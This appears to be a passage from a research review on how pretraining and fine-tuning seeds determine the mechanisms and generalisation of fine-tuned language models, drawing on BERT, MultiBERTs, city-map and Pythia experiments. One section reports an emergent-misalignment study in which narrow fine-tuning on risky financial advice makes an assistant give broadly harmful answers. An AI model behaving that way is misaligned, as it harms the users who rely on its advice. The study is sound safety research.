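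The models fell into two groups based on their convexity gaps. Linear paths connected models within each group, while loss barriers separated the two groups. The 12 models in the smaller group behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger group were more sensitive to sentence structure, but tended to accept any complete clause inside a sentence as implied by it. That shortcut fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply that the artist slept. On the HANS sentences where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer, the larger group averaged 30 percent accuracy and the smaller group 10 percent. On familiar sentences, they scored 84.4 and 83.9 percent.

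The separation between these regions lasted into the later part of fine-tuning. Juneja and colleagues followed models trained on a second task, recognising duplicate questions, and found that those near the boundary sometimes moved from the smaller group to the larger, but those well inside either group moved further in. They also checked whether reordering neurons would remove the barriers, but according to the method they used, the neurons were already aligned. So different seeds had taken copies of one base to different basins.

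Some of the supporting evidence is weak. On duplicate questions, the two groups differed by only about one point on the out-of-distribution test. On a third task, judging grammaticality, only one model out of 48 was disconnected from the rest, and it generalised better than they did. A model's region also doesn't fully determine its behaviour. Based on the averages and standard deviations that Juneja and colleagues report for the two groups, group membership accounts for about 29 percent of the variance in word-overlap scores, and the rest is variation among models in the same region.

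The disagreement with Neyshabur and colleagues may come partly from the difference between images and text. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers can rely on local textures, while understanding a sentence requires a structure that covers all of it. The number of runs also matters. If 12 models in 100 belong to a minority region, two randomly chosen models will lie in the same region 79 percent of the time, so a comparison of two runs could easily miss the minority.

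### Does longer pretraining leave fewer options?

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with slightly different settings. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, and these models did much better on the word-overlap test. The researchers took this as a hint that longer pretraining can remove the simple split they saw in BERT.

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, builds a broader argument on this. It argues that a lightly pretrained model has many features that could serve a new task about equally well, so runs with different seeds end up using different ones. In a heavily pretrained model, one set of features probably stands out as the most useful, and every run uses that set. On this view, fine-tuning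 has many options in BERT, which could still have improved a lot when pretraining stopped, and few in RoBERTa and T5, another Google language model. The post also cites reports that averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from RoBERTa gives a good model, which should only work if no barrier separates them.

If this is right, it would explain why the older experiments disagree. The author predicts that fine-tuning the largest language models of 2023 should depend strongly on the seed, because developers trained them on each text about once, which makes them more like BERT than RoBERTa in this respect. Current models therefore do not necessarily limit fine-tuning to fewer mechanisms.

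The argument has several weak steps, and its author presents it as speculation, written in about two hours, that experiments could test. According to the post, models fine-tuned from RoBERTa did not show the linear disconnection found in BERT. But the appendix by Juneja and colleagues describes barriers of similar size in both, with only the clear grouping missing in RoBERTa. The post also treats linear connection as a sign of shared mechanisms, which reverses the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues. BERT and RoBERTa also differ in more than the length of pretraining, and it isn't clear that one pass through a vast amount of text resembles BERT's many passes through a small amount.

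A more recent test also counts against the simple version. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. Two models with different seeds gave the same answer 98 percent of the time when judging the sentiment of film reviews, but only 68 percent of the time when choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Longer pretraining had not removed the influence of the seed. But these were ordinary test examples, and the disagreement was largest on some tasks with little training data, where some models may just have learned poorly, so it isn't evidence of distinct mechanisms of the kind found with HANS.

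The fine-tuning method can also narrow the outcomes. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's output layer alone before fine-tuning the rest of the network, the barriers shrank greatly, even though the base model was the same. How much the fine-tuned models differ therefore depends on both the base and the fine-tuning method, so an estimate of p(m | b) made with one method may not carry over to another.

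### Features that the base model already has

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, gave a more specific account of how a base model limits what fine-tuning finds. A feature here is a property of the input that is readable from the model's internal representation. Suppose a task has a target feature, which always gives the right label, and a spurious feature, which usually does. For example, the target might be whether a verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature whether the noun just before the verb is singular.

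To measure how easily one can read a feature from the base model, they trained a small classifier on the model's representations and counted the bits needed to transmit the feature's value for each example. They call this the minimum description length, or MDL, and fewer bits mean an easier feature. The relative extractability of the target is

MDL(spurious) / MDL(target),

so a high value means that the target is the easier of the two to read. They also varied how many training examples contained the spurious feature without the target. Such examples are the only evidence in the training data that the spurious feature is unreliable.

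In a small artificial task, the network learned the target with almost no such evidence when the two features were about equally easy, but failed even with a lot of it when the target was far harder. Lovering and colleagues then compared 20 pairs of features in real language models. The correlation between relative extractability and performance after fine-tuning was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for a simpler network without a pretrained language model. They note that they have not shown that extractability causes the choice of feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the finding to reinforcement learning, using small GPT-2 models on sentiment and toxicity tasks.

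These experiments did not measure how much results vary across seeds, but they suggest when seeds should matter. If one feature is much easier to read than its rivals, every run will probably use it, unless the training data strongly discourage that. If two features are about equally easy to read and the data don't distinguish them, which one a run uses depends more on chance. McCoy and colleagues similarly attributed the spread on HANS to many solutions that were about equally attractive to the model. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not bring out a feature that is hard to read from the base, even if the base contains it.

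### Emergent misalignment

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) extends these questions to models closer to those in current use and to behaviour that matters for safety. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning an assistant on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues investigated whether the same narrow training could also lead to a solution with less of this broad damage.

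Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant, on risky financial advice. They varied the learning schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time. Some schedules shrank the steps smoothly, some repeatedly raised and lowered them, and some began with a longer warm-up. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial advice at least as well as the other but gave better-aligned answers to other questions. Language models rated the answers from 0 to 100.

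The largest such gap looked like evidence of a different solution, but it was mostly noise from having few questions. It was 16 to 17 points on the original 24 test questions and shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points on sets of 200 and 320. How well a run had learned the harmful advice predicted its broad misalignment much better than its schedule did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs either ended in the same solution or reached different solutions that caused the same problem.

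This result is consistent with fine-tunings of one base ending up alike, but it covers one model and one data set. The experiment varied schedules instead of counting outcomes over many seeds, so it would probably miss a rare outcome, such as one that appears in one run out of a hundred. Models with different internal mechanisms could also get the same average rating over hundreds of answers.

The researchers also used the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answer would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20 and 50 percent of the variation across questions, both for the original assistant and for the base model from which its developers had made it. Some of this could reflect the questions themselves, because a question that invites harmful answers might do so in any model. Zhang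 and colleagues suggest a comparison with a different family of models, which would help to settle this, but have not yet made it.

They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for test questions in much the same directions as those for the training questions. These shifts were more alike when the model had already represented the two sets of questions similarly, although this relation was much weaker in the last layer than in the middle of the network. The harmful behavior apparently spread to questions that the model already represented like the training questions. Different narrow data sets still produced different patterns of harm in the same model.

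### What "near the base" means

Models fine-tuned from one base can stay close to it in weights and still behave differently. McCoy and colleagues' models all started from the same weights and were fine-tuned only briefly. Yet when Juneja and colleagues measured the plain distance between the weights of each pair, the distances separated the models into strong groups that also predicted how they generalised. Weight differences that are small compared with the distance between two networks trained from scratch can still determine which shortcut a model uses. The distance between fine-tuned models also depends on the task. On chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues' two fine-tuned copies were 200 apart, not much closer than the 255 between networks trained from scratch, but there was still no barrier between the two copies.

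Pretraining more plausibly limits which features the fine-tuned models use. Fine-tuning mostly selects among features that are easy to read from the base and changes how much weight each one gets. If several of these features fit the training data equally well, p(m | b), the distribution over mechanisms given the base, can be spread over quite different mechanisms.

Varying the fine-tuning seed can measure how much models from one base differ, but it cannot show what limits those differences. None of the hundred BERT models learned to handle passives, and two explanations fit this equally well. The released BERT may have lacked an easily readable feature for who did what to whom in a passive sentence, and a different pretraining run might have supplied it. Or the fine-tuning data may have rewarded word overlap so consistently that any BERT would have failed. Under either explanation, more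 fine-tunings of the same base would fail in the same way. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models would vary even more if BERT's pretraining were also repeated, but testing that required more than one pretrained BERT.

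## What did the first experiments that varied both seeds find?

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly at Google, were the first to repeat both pretraining and fine-tuning with different seeds. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on ordinary tests. For example, the small networks that learned different rules for labelling parentheses came from an underspecified procedure.

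The team pretrained BERT-large five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each base model 20 times per task. That gave 100 models per task, as many as McCoy and colleagues had made from a single base model.

### Gender stereotypes in a hundred models

In two of the tasks, the models could use gender stereotypes as a shortcut. In one, a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, and it may rate a sentence about a nurse as closer to one about a woman than to one about a man. In the other, pronoun resolution, it works out whom "he" or "she" refers to, and it may prefer to link "she" to the nurse. The researchers measured the correlation between a model's gender leaning for each occupation and the real proportion of women in it. A correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means the leanings follow the proportions exactly.

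The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 on sentence similarity and from 0.26 to 0.51 on pronoun resolution. The models were nearly equally accurate on the tasks, so a developer who chose one by accuracy would have left its degree of stereotyping more or less to chance.

Models fine-tuned from the same base clustered together. D'Amour and colleagues measured this with the F statistic. The table below converts their F values to between-base shares, using n = 20. The last column gives the usual 95 percent interval for this design, which assumes normally distributed scores.

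| Property measured | F | Between-base share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype reliance, sentence similarity | 9.66 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.80 |
| Stereotype reliance, pronoun resolution | 7.91 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.76 |
| Accuracy, pronoun resolution | 48.98 | 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.95 |
| Language-inference stress tests, lowest F | 4.83 | 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.66 |
| Language-inference stress tests, highest F | 25.11 | 0.55 | 0.28 to 0.91 |

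Each seed's share of the variance does not show how large the variance is. Accuracy on pronouns hardly varied, and most of that small variation came from the base model. Stereotype reliance varied a lot, and by these estimates about 70 percent of its variance came from fine-tuning. Both seeds therefore affected it, though the fine-tuning seed probably mattered more.

The stress tests were harder versions of McCoy and colleagues' task of judging whether one sentence implies another. They included HANS and tests that require a model to handle numbers or negation, for example. If the base model accounts for 16 to 55 percent of the variance on such tests, the variance for the whole procedure is 1.2 to 2.2 times the variance among fine-tuning runs from one base model. So McCoy and colleagues probably underestimated the full spread, as they suspected, but a good part of it was visible in the runs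 from their single BERT.

The intervals are wide because there were only five base models, and no number of extra fine-tuning runs on those five would have narrowed them much. The hundred sentence-similarity models estimate the whole procedure's average stereotype reliance about as precisely as 15 independent runs would, and its average pronoun accuracy about as precisely as seven would.

D'Amour and colleagues also warn that the assumptions of an F-test probably do not hold here. The test assumes that scores are normally distributed within each group, with equal variance across groups, but fine-tuning results may well vary more for one base model than for another. This affects the share less than the p-values, because the share needs only the variances, but the intervals in the table depend on the same assumptions. The captions to the paper's tables also invert F, describing it as the variation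 within groups divided by the variation between them. The main text defines it as the reverse, which is the only definition that makes sense of values this large.

### Stereotypes before fine-tuning

If the base model accounts for part of the stereotyping, base models should differ measurably before any fine-tuning. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) pretrained BERT-base and BERT-large five times each and tested the base models on pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and the other with the stereotype reversed. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50 means no preference.

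On CrowS-Pairs, one of these tests, the five BERT-base models averaged 68.9 on religious stereotypes, with a standard deviation of 8.0 points between seeds. On racial stereotypes they averaged 54.4, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The researchers then fine-tuned all ten models on three ordinary tasks, and accuracy barely depended on the seed. BERT-base averaged 91.2 percent on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

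Some of the variation in stereotype scores could come from the tests being short. If each seed only flipped some answers at random, each independently of the others, the standard deviation would be at most 50/√N points on a test with N pairs. That limit is 4.9 points for the 105 religious pairs and 2.2 for the 516 racial pairs. The observed standard deviations were larger, so the seeds probably also differed in a consistent tendency. On StereoSet, a second test with 4,226 pairs, the limit is 0.8 points and the observed standard deviation was 0.7, so random flips could explain all of the variation.

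Later studies disagree in the same way. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) compared BERT models from different pretraining seeds profession by profession and found that their bias scores were only weakly correlated, though every correlation was above 0.40. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, attributes the large variance in its own bias measures to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how much base models differ, and Aribandi and colleagues advise researchers to apply a result from a single model only to that model.

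### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Five pretraining runs are too few to show how common an unusual base model is. Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs, a set of 25 models of the smaller BERT-base size that differ only in their pretraining seeds. Each pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, and the full set took 43,200. Anyone who downloads the models can study variation across pretraining seeds using only the compute needed for fine-tuning.

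On ordinary test examples, the choice of base model made only a modest difference. Two models fine-tuned for language inference gave the same answer 93.6 percent of the time if they shared a base model and 90.1 percent if they did not. The first figure is close to the 93.1 percent that McCoy and colleagues found. On the HANS examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer, agreement was 88.3 percent with a shared base model and 81.9 percent without one, and accuracy could differ by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

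These agreement rates also show how much the base model contributes to disagreement on single answers. Models with the same base disagree only because of fine-tuning, so the extra disagreement between models with different bases comes from the base. On the unfamiliar HANS examples, models with the same base disagree 11.7 percent of the time and models with different bases 18.1 percent, so the base accounts for 1 − 11.7/18.1, or about 35 percent, of the second rate. On ordinary examples both rates are lower, at 6.4 and 9.9 percent, but the base's share is the same.

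A developer could not have predicted these differences from the pretraining loss. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) followed five of the MultiBERTs through pretraining. The average size of the weights at first fell in two runs and rose in the other three, then reached about the same value in all five. The loss fell at roughly the same rate in every run.

The main MultiBERTs study is also about pronouns. Sellam and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide which person a pronoun refers to, using the internal representations of a BERT whose weights were held fixed. They trained five classifiers with different seeds for each base model and tested them on 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. As in the earlier experiment, the bias score is a correlation with the real proportion of women in each occupation. Accuracy was about 62.6 percent across pretraining seeds, with a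 standard deviation of 1.2 points, while the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

To check how much of this came from pretraining, the researchers averaged the five scores for each base model. These averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. The researchers then averaged random sets of five scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of base model. If pretraining made no difference, the random sets' averages would vary as much as the base models' averages, but their standard deviation was only 0.05.

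Those two numbers are enough for a rough between-base share. Grouping inflates the variance of an average by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and here n is 5, so

(0.11/0.05)² = 4.84 = 1 + 4ρ,

which gives a ρ of 0.96. The published figures have only two decimals, and allowing for the rounding ρ could be as low as about 0.66. Either way it is far above the 0.26 for pronoun stereotypes in BERT-large. The size of the model and the number of base models could both contribute to the gap. The frozen encoder matters too, since it leaves the fine-tuning seed little to act on, so the share would probably be lower if the whole network were trained.

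With only five scores per base, each average still depended partly on luck, so Sellam and colleagues took five of the base models and trained 25 more classifiers on each. Four of the five now looked more alike, but seed 1 stood apart. Its average bias was 0.571, against 0.368 for seed 0, a difference of 0.203 (p = 0.009). That p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison was made after seeing that seed 1 stood out from the other four. Still, the extra fine-tuning runs showed that some apparent differences between bases were noise and that seed 1's difference was not.

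### The Multi-Bootstrap

A researcher with results from 25 base models, five classifiers on each and 60 occupations has three sources of luck to deal with. The MultiBERTs paper proposes a method for this called the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a result by drawing new samples from the data already collected, as if those data were the whole population. The Multi-Bootstrap draws base models and test items at the same time:

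1. Arrange the results in a grid with a column for each base model and a row for each test item. If a base model has several fine-tunings, average over them.
2. Draw columns at random until there are as many as in the original grid, putting each one back after drawing it. Some base models will appear twice or more and others not at all. Draw the rows in the same way.
3. Work out the score for each drawn column on the drawn rows, and average the scores.
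4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 averages estimates how far the original average may lie from the average over all possible pretraining seeds and test items.

The same method can test a change to the training procedure. The researcher calculates the difference between the old and new procedures in every repetition, and the p-value is the fraction of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign. If the researcher applied the change to each existing base model, they draw both versions of a model together, which removes much of the variation between bases. If the new models come from separate pretraining runs, the researcher draws the two sets independently.

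Sellam and colleagues tested a treatment for gender bias by continuing the pretraining of each MultiBERT for 50,000 steps on text in which "he" and "she" had been randomly swapped. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001 in a paired test). This drop of 0.162 is smaller than the 0.203 gap between the models from seeds 0 and 1, which had the same training data and differed only by chance. Someone comparing one untreated model with one treated model from another pretraining run could easily have concluded that the treatment made the bias worse.

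They then pretrained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start. These had an average bias score of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that got the swapped text only at the end. The p-value was 0.132, so the difference could well be due to chance. When they drew only the base models at random and kept the 60 occupations fixed, the p-value fell to 0.005. When they drew only the occupations at random and kept the base models fixed, it was 0.053. A researcher who accounted only for the seeds would have reported a clear improvement that may hold only for these 60 occupations.

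The Multi-Bootstrap needs several pretraining runs to support claims about the average result of a procedure. With only one base model, every resample uses that same model, so the estimate includes no uncertainty from pretraining, however many fine-tuning runs there are. The proof that the method works also assumes large numbers of seeds and test items, and 25 seeds is not a large number.

It is also poorly suited to rare outcomes. If one pretraining run in a hundred produced some mechanism, 25 runs would miss it 78 percent of the time. Every bootstrap sample would then give a frequency of zero, so the estimate would show no uncertainty. The average bias score is safer to estimate this way because every base model contributes to it.

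The method also cannot show whether a single outside model, such as the BERT that Google released in 2018, is another random draw from the procedure that produced the 25 MultiBERTs. The released BERT, which McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, did better than all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Luck in pretraining may explain this, but the original training text is not available, and the MultiBERTs researchers could not match the released model on every task with the same settings. With the million steps given in the original paper, their models matched it on question answering but fell behind on the other benchmarks. With two million, they caught up on those benchmarks and overtook it on question answering.

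### Models of images and text

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) repeated both pretraining and fine-tuning for five BERT-like models that take an image and a sentence as input. The researchers pretrained all five on the same 2.77 million captioned images with the same settings. In one experiment, they pretrained each model ten times and fine-tuned each result once on each of four tasks. In the other, they pretrained each model once and fine-tuned that pretrained model ten times on two of the tasks.

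Across the ten fine-tunings of one base, the standard deviation averaged 0.3 points, but a model's best and worst scores often differed by a point or more. Repeating the pretraining also moved scores by more than a point on several tasks, enough to change the order in a close comparison. The LXMERT design varied most. Its first pretraining run happened to be its worst, and that run scored 10 points below the average of the ten at finding the right caption for a picture. A team with only that run would have rejected the design too quickly. The paper concludes that nobody should claim a new best result from a single run.

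The experiment is less informative about the separate effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds than D'Amour and colleagues' because it did not cross them. The variance across the ten pretraining runs includes both effects, since each run had its own fine-tuning, while the variance across the ten fine-tunings of a single base includes only the effect of fine-tuning. Subtracting the second variance from the first would estimate the variance between bases only if that single base was typical.

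All fifty pretraining runs also started from the weights of one text-only BERT. The pretraining seed changed the order of the captioned images and the initial weights of the parts that BERT lacks, such as those that process the image. The runs were therefore a kind of fine-tuning of that BERT, and the variation among them doesn't include differences that would come from repeating the text pretraining with a new seed.

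### Why the mix depends on the property

A larger crossed experiment attributes a much larger share of the variance to fine-tuning. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes, then fine-tuned every base model five times on each of three tasks. To make this feasible, they cut the length of the pretraining texts from 512 tokens to 128. For each test example, they measured how much whether a model got it right varied with the pretraining seed and with the fine-tuning seed, then averaged these variances over the examples.

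Fine-tuning contributed between two and eight times as much variance as pretraining. For language inference, pretraining's share of the variance works out to 0.32 for the smallest model and 0.14 for BERT-large. Two copies of BERT-large fine-tuned from the same base disagreed on 8.6 percent of examples, and two from different bases disagreed on 10.1 percent.

Nearly all of these disagreements cancel out in the total score. The overall accuracy of BERT-large had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, because a model that loses one example usually gains another. Most of the variance in single answers therefore seems to come from borderline examples, where a new fine-tuning seed is enough to change the answer. Adding up the score over many examples removes most of that noise but keeps any effect that shifts a model's answers in a consistent direction. If that effect comes from the representations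 learned in pretraining, the base model will account for more of the variance in the total than in single answers.

That would explain why the share for BERT-large is 0.14 for single answers in one experiment and 0.71 for overall pronoun accuracy in another. It would not explain why the share for overall stereotype reliance in BERT-large was only 0.26 to 0.30. The tasks and training settings also differed between the experiments, and the estimates from five base models are very uncertain. Still, in the crossed experiments, neither source was negligible, and the share for one property did not reliably predict the share for another. For example, finding that pretraining seeds hardly affect accuracy on familiar questions is little evidence about how much they affect a shortcut such as stereotyping.

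## Can the pretraining seed decide how a fine-tuned model generalises?

The BERT experiments showed that base models pretrained from different seeds generalise differently, but they didn't show what one model had learned that another hadn't. That is hard to find out for English, because nobody knows what its ideal internal representation would look like. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park instead used a world whose ideal representation they knew, a flat map of cities, and models small enough to pretrain hundreds of times. In this world, the pretraining seed mostly decided how a fine-tuned model generalised.

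### A world of 5,175 cities

Park (2026) had built the world for an earlier paper, *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. It has 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and 100 invented ones in the middle of the Atlantic. Each city has a position on the map and a random identification number. The models are trained on millions of short statements that refer to the cities by number and never give their positions. The statements cover seven geometric tasks, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle that three of them form. Half of the training examples also introduce a few temporary points, with their coordinates written out, and state relations that involve them. To predict the answers well, a model has to reconstruct the cities' positions from the relations alone, in some internal equivalent of the map. Each model has six layers and, judging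 by its dimensions, about 1.6 million weights.

Fine-tuning then taught a new task, in which each question named the four endpoint cities of two line segments and asked for the signed angle between the segments, so the direction of the turn mattered. The four cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed the two groups, for example by asking for the angle between a segment in South America and one in Asia. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

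A model can answer the fine-tuning questions perfectly with two separate maps, one of the Americas and one of everywhere else. If one map is rotated 40 degrees relative to the other, every angle within the Americas is still right, but an angle between an American segment and an Asian one is wrong by 40 degrees. The test therefore checks whether the model has all the cities on one map. It could learn this from the pretraining data, which relate cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere, but not from the fine-tuning data.

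Random guessing scores 0.06 on the test, and always giving the most common answer scores 0.10. Yang and Park also pretrained some models on data that never related the Americas to the rest of the world, and none of these scored above 0.20. They therefore counted a model as generalising only if it scored above 0.205.

### Same loss, different scores

Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in their seed, and the final losses all lay within a 5 percent band. They then fine-tuned every model in the same way, with the same fine-tuning seed. Scores on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50: 216 models failed to generalise, 47 scored between 0.205 and 0.30, and 15 scored above 0.30. Most had learned the fine-tuning task, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on questions within one group. These test scores are somewhat inflated because Yang and Park tested each model repeatedly during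 fine-tuning and kept its best result.

Small differences in loss could still have mattered, so the researchers also compared models at the same loss. For 266 of the seeds, they fine-tuned for half as long from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through pretraining) at which the loss first reached 0.96. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. They correlated at 0.84 with the same seeds' scores at the end of pretraining, so the ranking of the seeds was largely settled by the time the loss reached 0.96. Park found something similar in the earlier models, whose internal maps hardly changed after roughly the first 15 percent of training.

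The scores so far come from one fine-tuning run per base model. To see how much the fine-tuning seed could change them, the researchers fine-tuned seven base models with 14 seeds each.

| Score in the first fine-tuning | Lowest of 14 | Median | Highest of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
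| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| 0.205 or less | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |
| 0.205 or less | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |

These are the seven hand-picked bases, for which the between-base share of the variance was 90 percent, against 74 percent for 43 random bases. The usual 95 percent interval for the random bases' share runs only from about 65 to 82 percent. One of the seven hand-picked models scored 0.40 or more, although only three of the 278 models did. Among the 43 random bases, average scores had a standard deviation of 0.036, while scores for the same base had a standard deviation of 0.021 across fine-tuning seeds.

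Even the lower figure is far above the 26 to 30 percent that D'Amour and colleagues' results imply for gender stereotypes in BERT-large. A likely reason is that if a model finishes pretraining with two separate maps, fine-tuning questions that never connect the maps can't teach it to do so. Any BERT, by contrast, has already picked up gender stereotypes, and fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken its reliance on them.

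### Initial weights and data order

Some initial weights may lead to higher scores whatever the data order. To test this, Yang and Park took ten seeds with scores from across the range and paired the initial weights of each with the data order of every other. They pretrained each of the 90 new combinations in full and then fine-tuned it.

A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights or its data order did in the new combinations. The original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of the same initial weights under other data orders, and of 0.02 with the average score of the same data order under other initial weights. The seed with the highest original score, 0.41, averaged 0.15 when only its initial weights were kept and 0.18 when only its data order was kept. The best new combination scored 0.36, higher than either of the two seeds it came from, which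 had scored 0.30 and 0.25. Of the 90 new combinations, 14 generalised.

Yang and Park read this as evidence that the outcome depends on the combination of weights and order. But they ran each combination only once, so they could not distinguish a real interaction from the differences that can arise even between runs with the same seed.

Early training can be extremely sensitive to small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on identical data in identical order, changing as little as a single weight in one copy. The copies reliably ended up in different low-loss regions if the change was made early in training, but not if it was made later. If pretraining is this sensitive, a good outcome depends on the whole run, and there may be no initial weights that reliably produce one. Kwok and colleagues also found pretrained networks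 to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, which fits the idea that much of the variation between fine-tuned models comes from their base models. But stability varied greatly between fine-tuning tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

### Changing the representation directly

These results show that something about the base model determines the outcome, but base models from different seeds differ in many ways. Yang and Park suspected that the internal map was responsible, so they intervened on it.

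In the most drastic intervention, the researchers gave the model the true map. Throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, they added each city's real coordinates, passed through a learned linear transformation, to the model's activations for that city at every layer after the first. They used six pretraining seeds and four fine-tuning seeds, in a slightly different set-up with eight pretraining tasks. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they gave each city the coordinates of some other city, the score stayed at 0.17, so extra input alone did not help. Removing the coordinates at test time lowered the scores to chance or below, which means the models relied on the supplied map and had not built a good one of their own. The experiment shows how well a small model can do with the right geometry, but not that differences in geometry explain why some ordinary seeds do better than others.

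For that, the researchers copied the representation of a good model, the teacher, into a bad one, the recipient. They added a term to the recipient's loss:

λ × the average over the training text of ‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the list of activations in the recipient's fifth layer on input x, h_teacher(x) is the same for the teacher, and λ is the weight on the term. The recipient was first trained with this term for a while, then fine-tuned with the term still active. The teacher had only been pretrained, so it could not pass on anything learned from the new task. Two recipients' scores rose from 0.09 to 0.28 and from 0.07 to 0.27. An equal amount of extra pretraining without a teacher raised the first recipient's score only to 0.10.

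Copying only the teacher's outputs had no such effect. Training the same recipients to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token closed more than half of the gap between their probabilities and the teacher's, yet both recipients scored 0.07 after fine-tuning. Giving the matching term five times the weight raised this to 0.11 and 0.10. Before any copying, the recipients already agreed with the teacher on the most likely next token 81 percent of the time, so there was little left to copy. Two base models can therefore make similar predictions throughout pretraining and still respond very differently to the same fine-tuning.

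The copying worked even for a model whose pretraining data never related the two groups of cities. Its score rose from 0.08 to 0.32, so the teacher's map had joined the two groups.

The teacher's pull had to continue during fine-tuning, which weakens the claim that copying transfers a lucky seed's advantage. When the researchers switched it off after the first stage, one recipient reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and the other got no further than 0.10. So the result depends partly on what constrains a model during fine-tuning, as well as on where it starts.

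They also copied each of 274 teachers into the same bad recipient, and all of them improved it, including those that had generalised badly themselves. The improvement had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's own score under a gentler form of fine-tuning, which penalises changes to the model's internal representation. In a smaller test with 29 teachers and three recipients, it had a correlation of −0.21 with the teacher's score under ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning scores also depend on how much fine-tuning damages the map. That is plausible, since models whose weights changed more in fine-tuning tended to generalise worse. But it means that the researchers ranked the 278 models by a slightly different quality from the one a teacher passes on.

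### The Pythia experiments

Yang and Park repeated part of this with language models pretrained on real text, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which have roughly 160 million and 410 million weights. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine of the ten pretraining seeds available for each size.

The new task used 400 invented people, 60 invented cities and 20 invented countries. The fine-tuning text stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included a question about which country they lived in, with the answer. The test consisted of the same question about the other 160 people, so the model had to combine two facts it had learned separately. Guessing a country would score 0.05, and the base models scored 0 before fine-tuning.

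After fine-tuning, the ten smaller models scored from 0.21 to 0.32 and the ten larger ones from 0.30 to 0.54. Each base model had only one fine-tuning seed in this comparison, so we can't calculate how much of the spread comes from the base models, and some of it is probably chance in fine-tuning. For two of the weaker large models, four more fine-tuning runs averaged 0.28 and 0.37, close to their first scores of 0.30 and 0.39, so the spread was not all chance.

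Copying the activations of a stronger model helped here too:

| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Held near its own starting state | Copying from another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest 160M model | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| First weak 410M model | 0.28 | 0.34 to 0.42 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| Second weak 410M model | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.48 to 0.55 |

The middle column shows a control in which the added term pulled the recipient towards its own activations from before fine-tuning. The figures are for layer 10 of 12 in the smaller model and layers 20 and 22 of 24 in the larger. Copying earlier layers added little beyond the control. In a preliminary trial with layers 8 and 12 of the larger model and a much stronger pull, copying never did better than the control, so the researchers found the successful settings by searching. As with the cities, copying only the outputs made the models agree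 on 92 to 96 percent of next tokens, but the test scores stayed close to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

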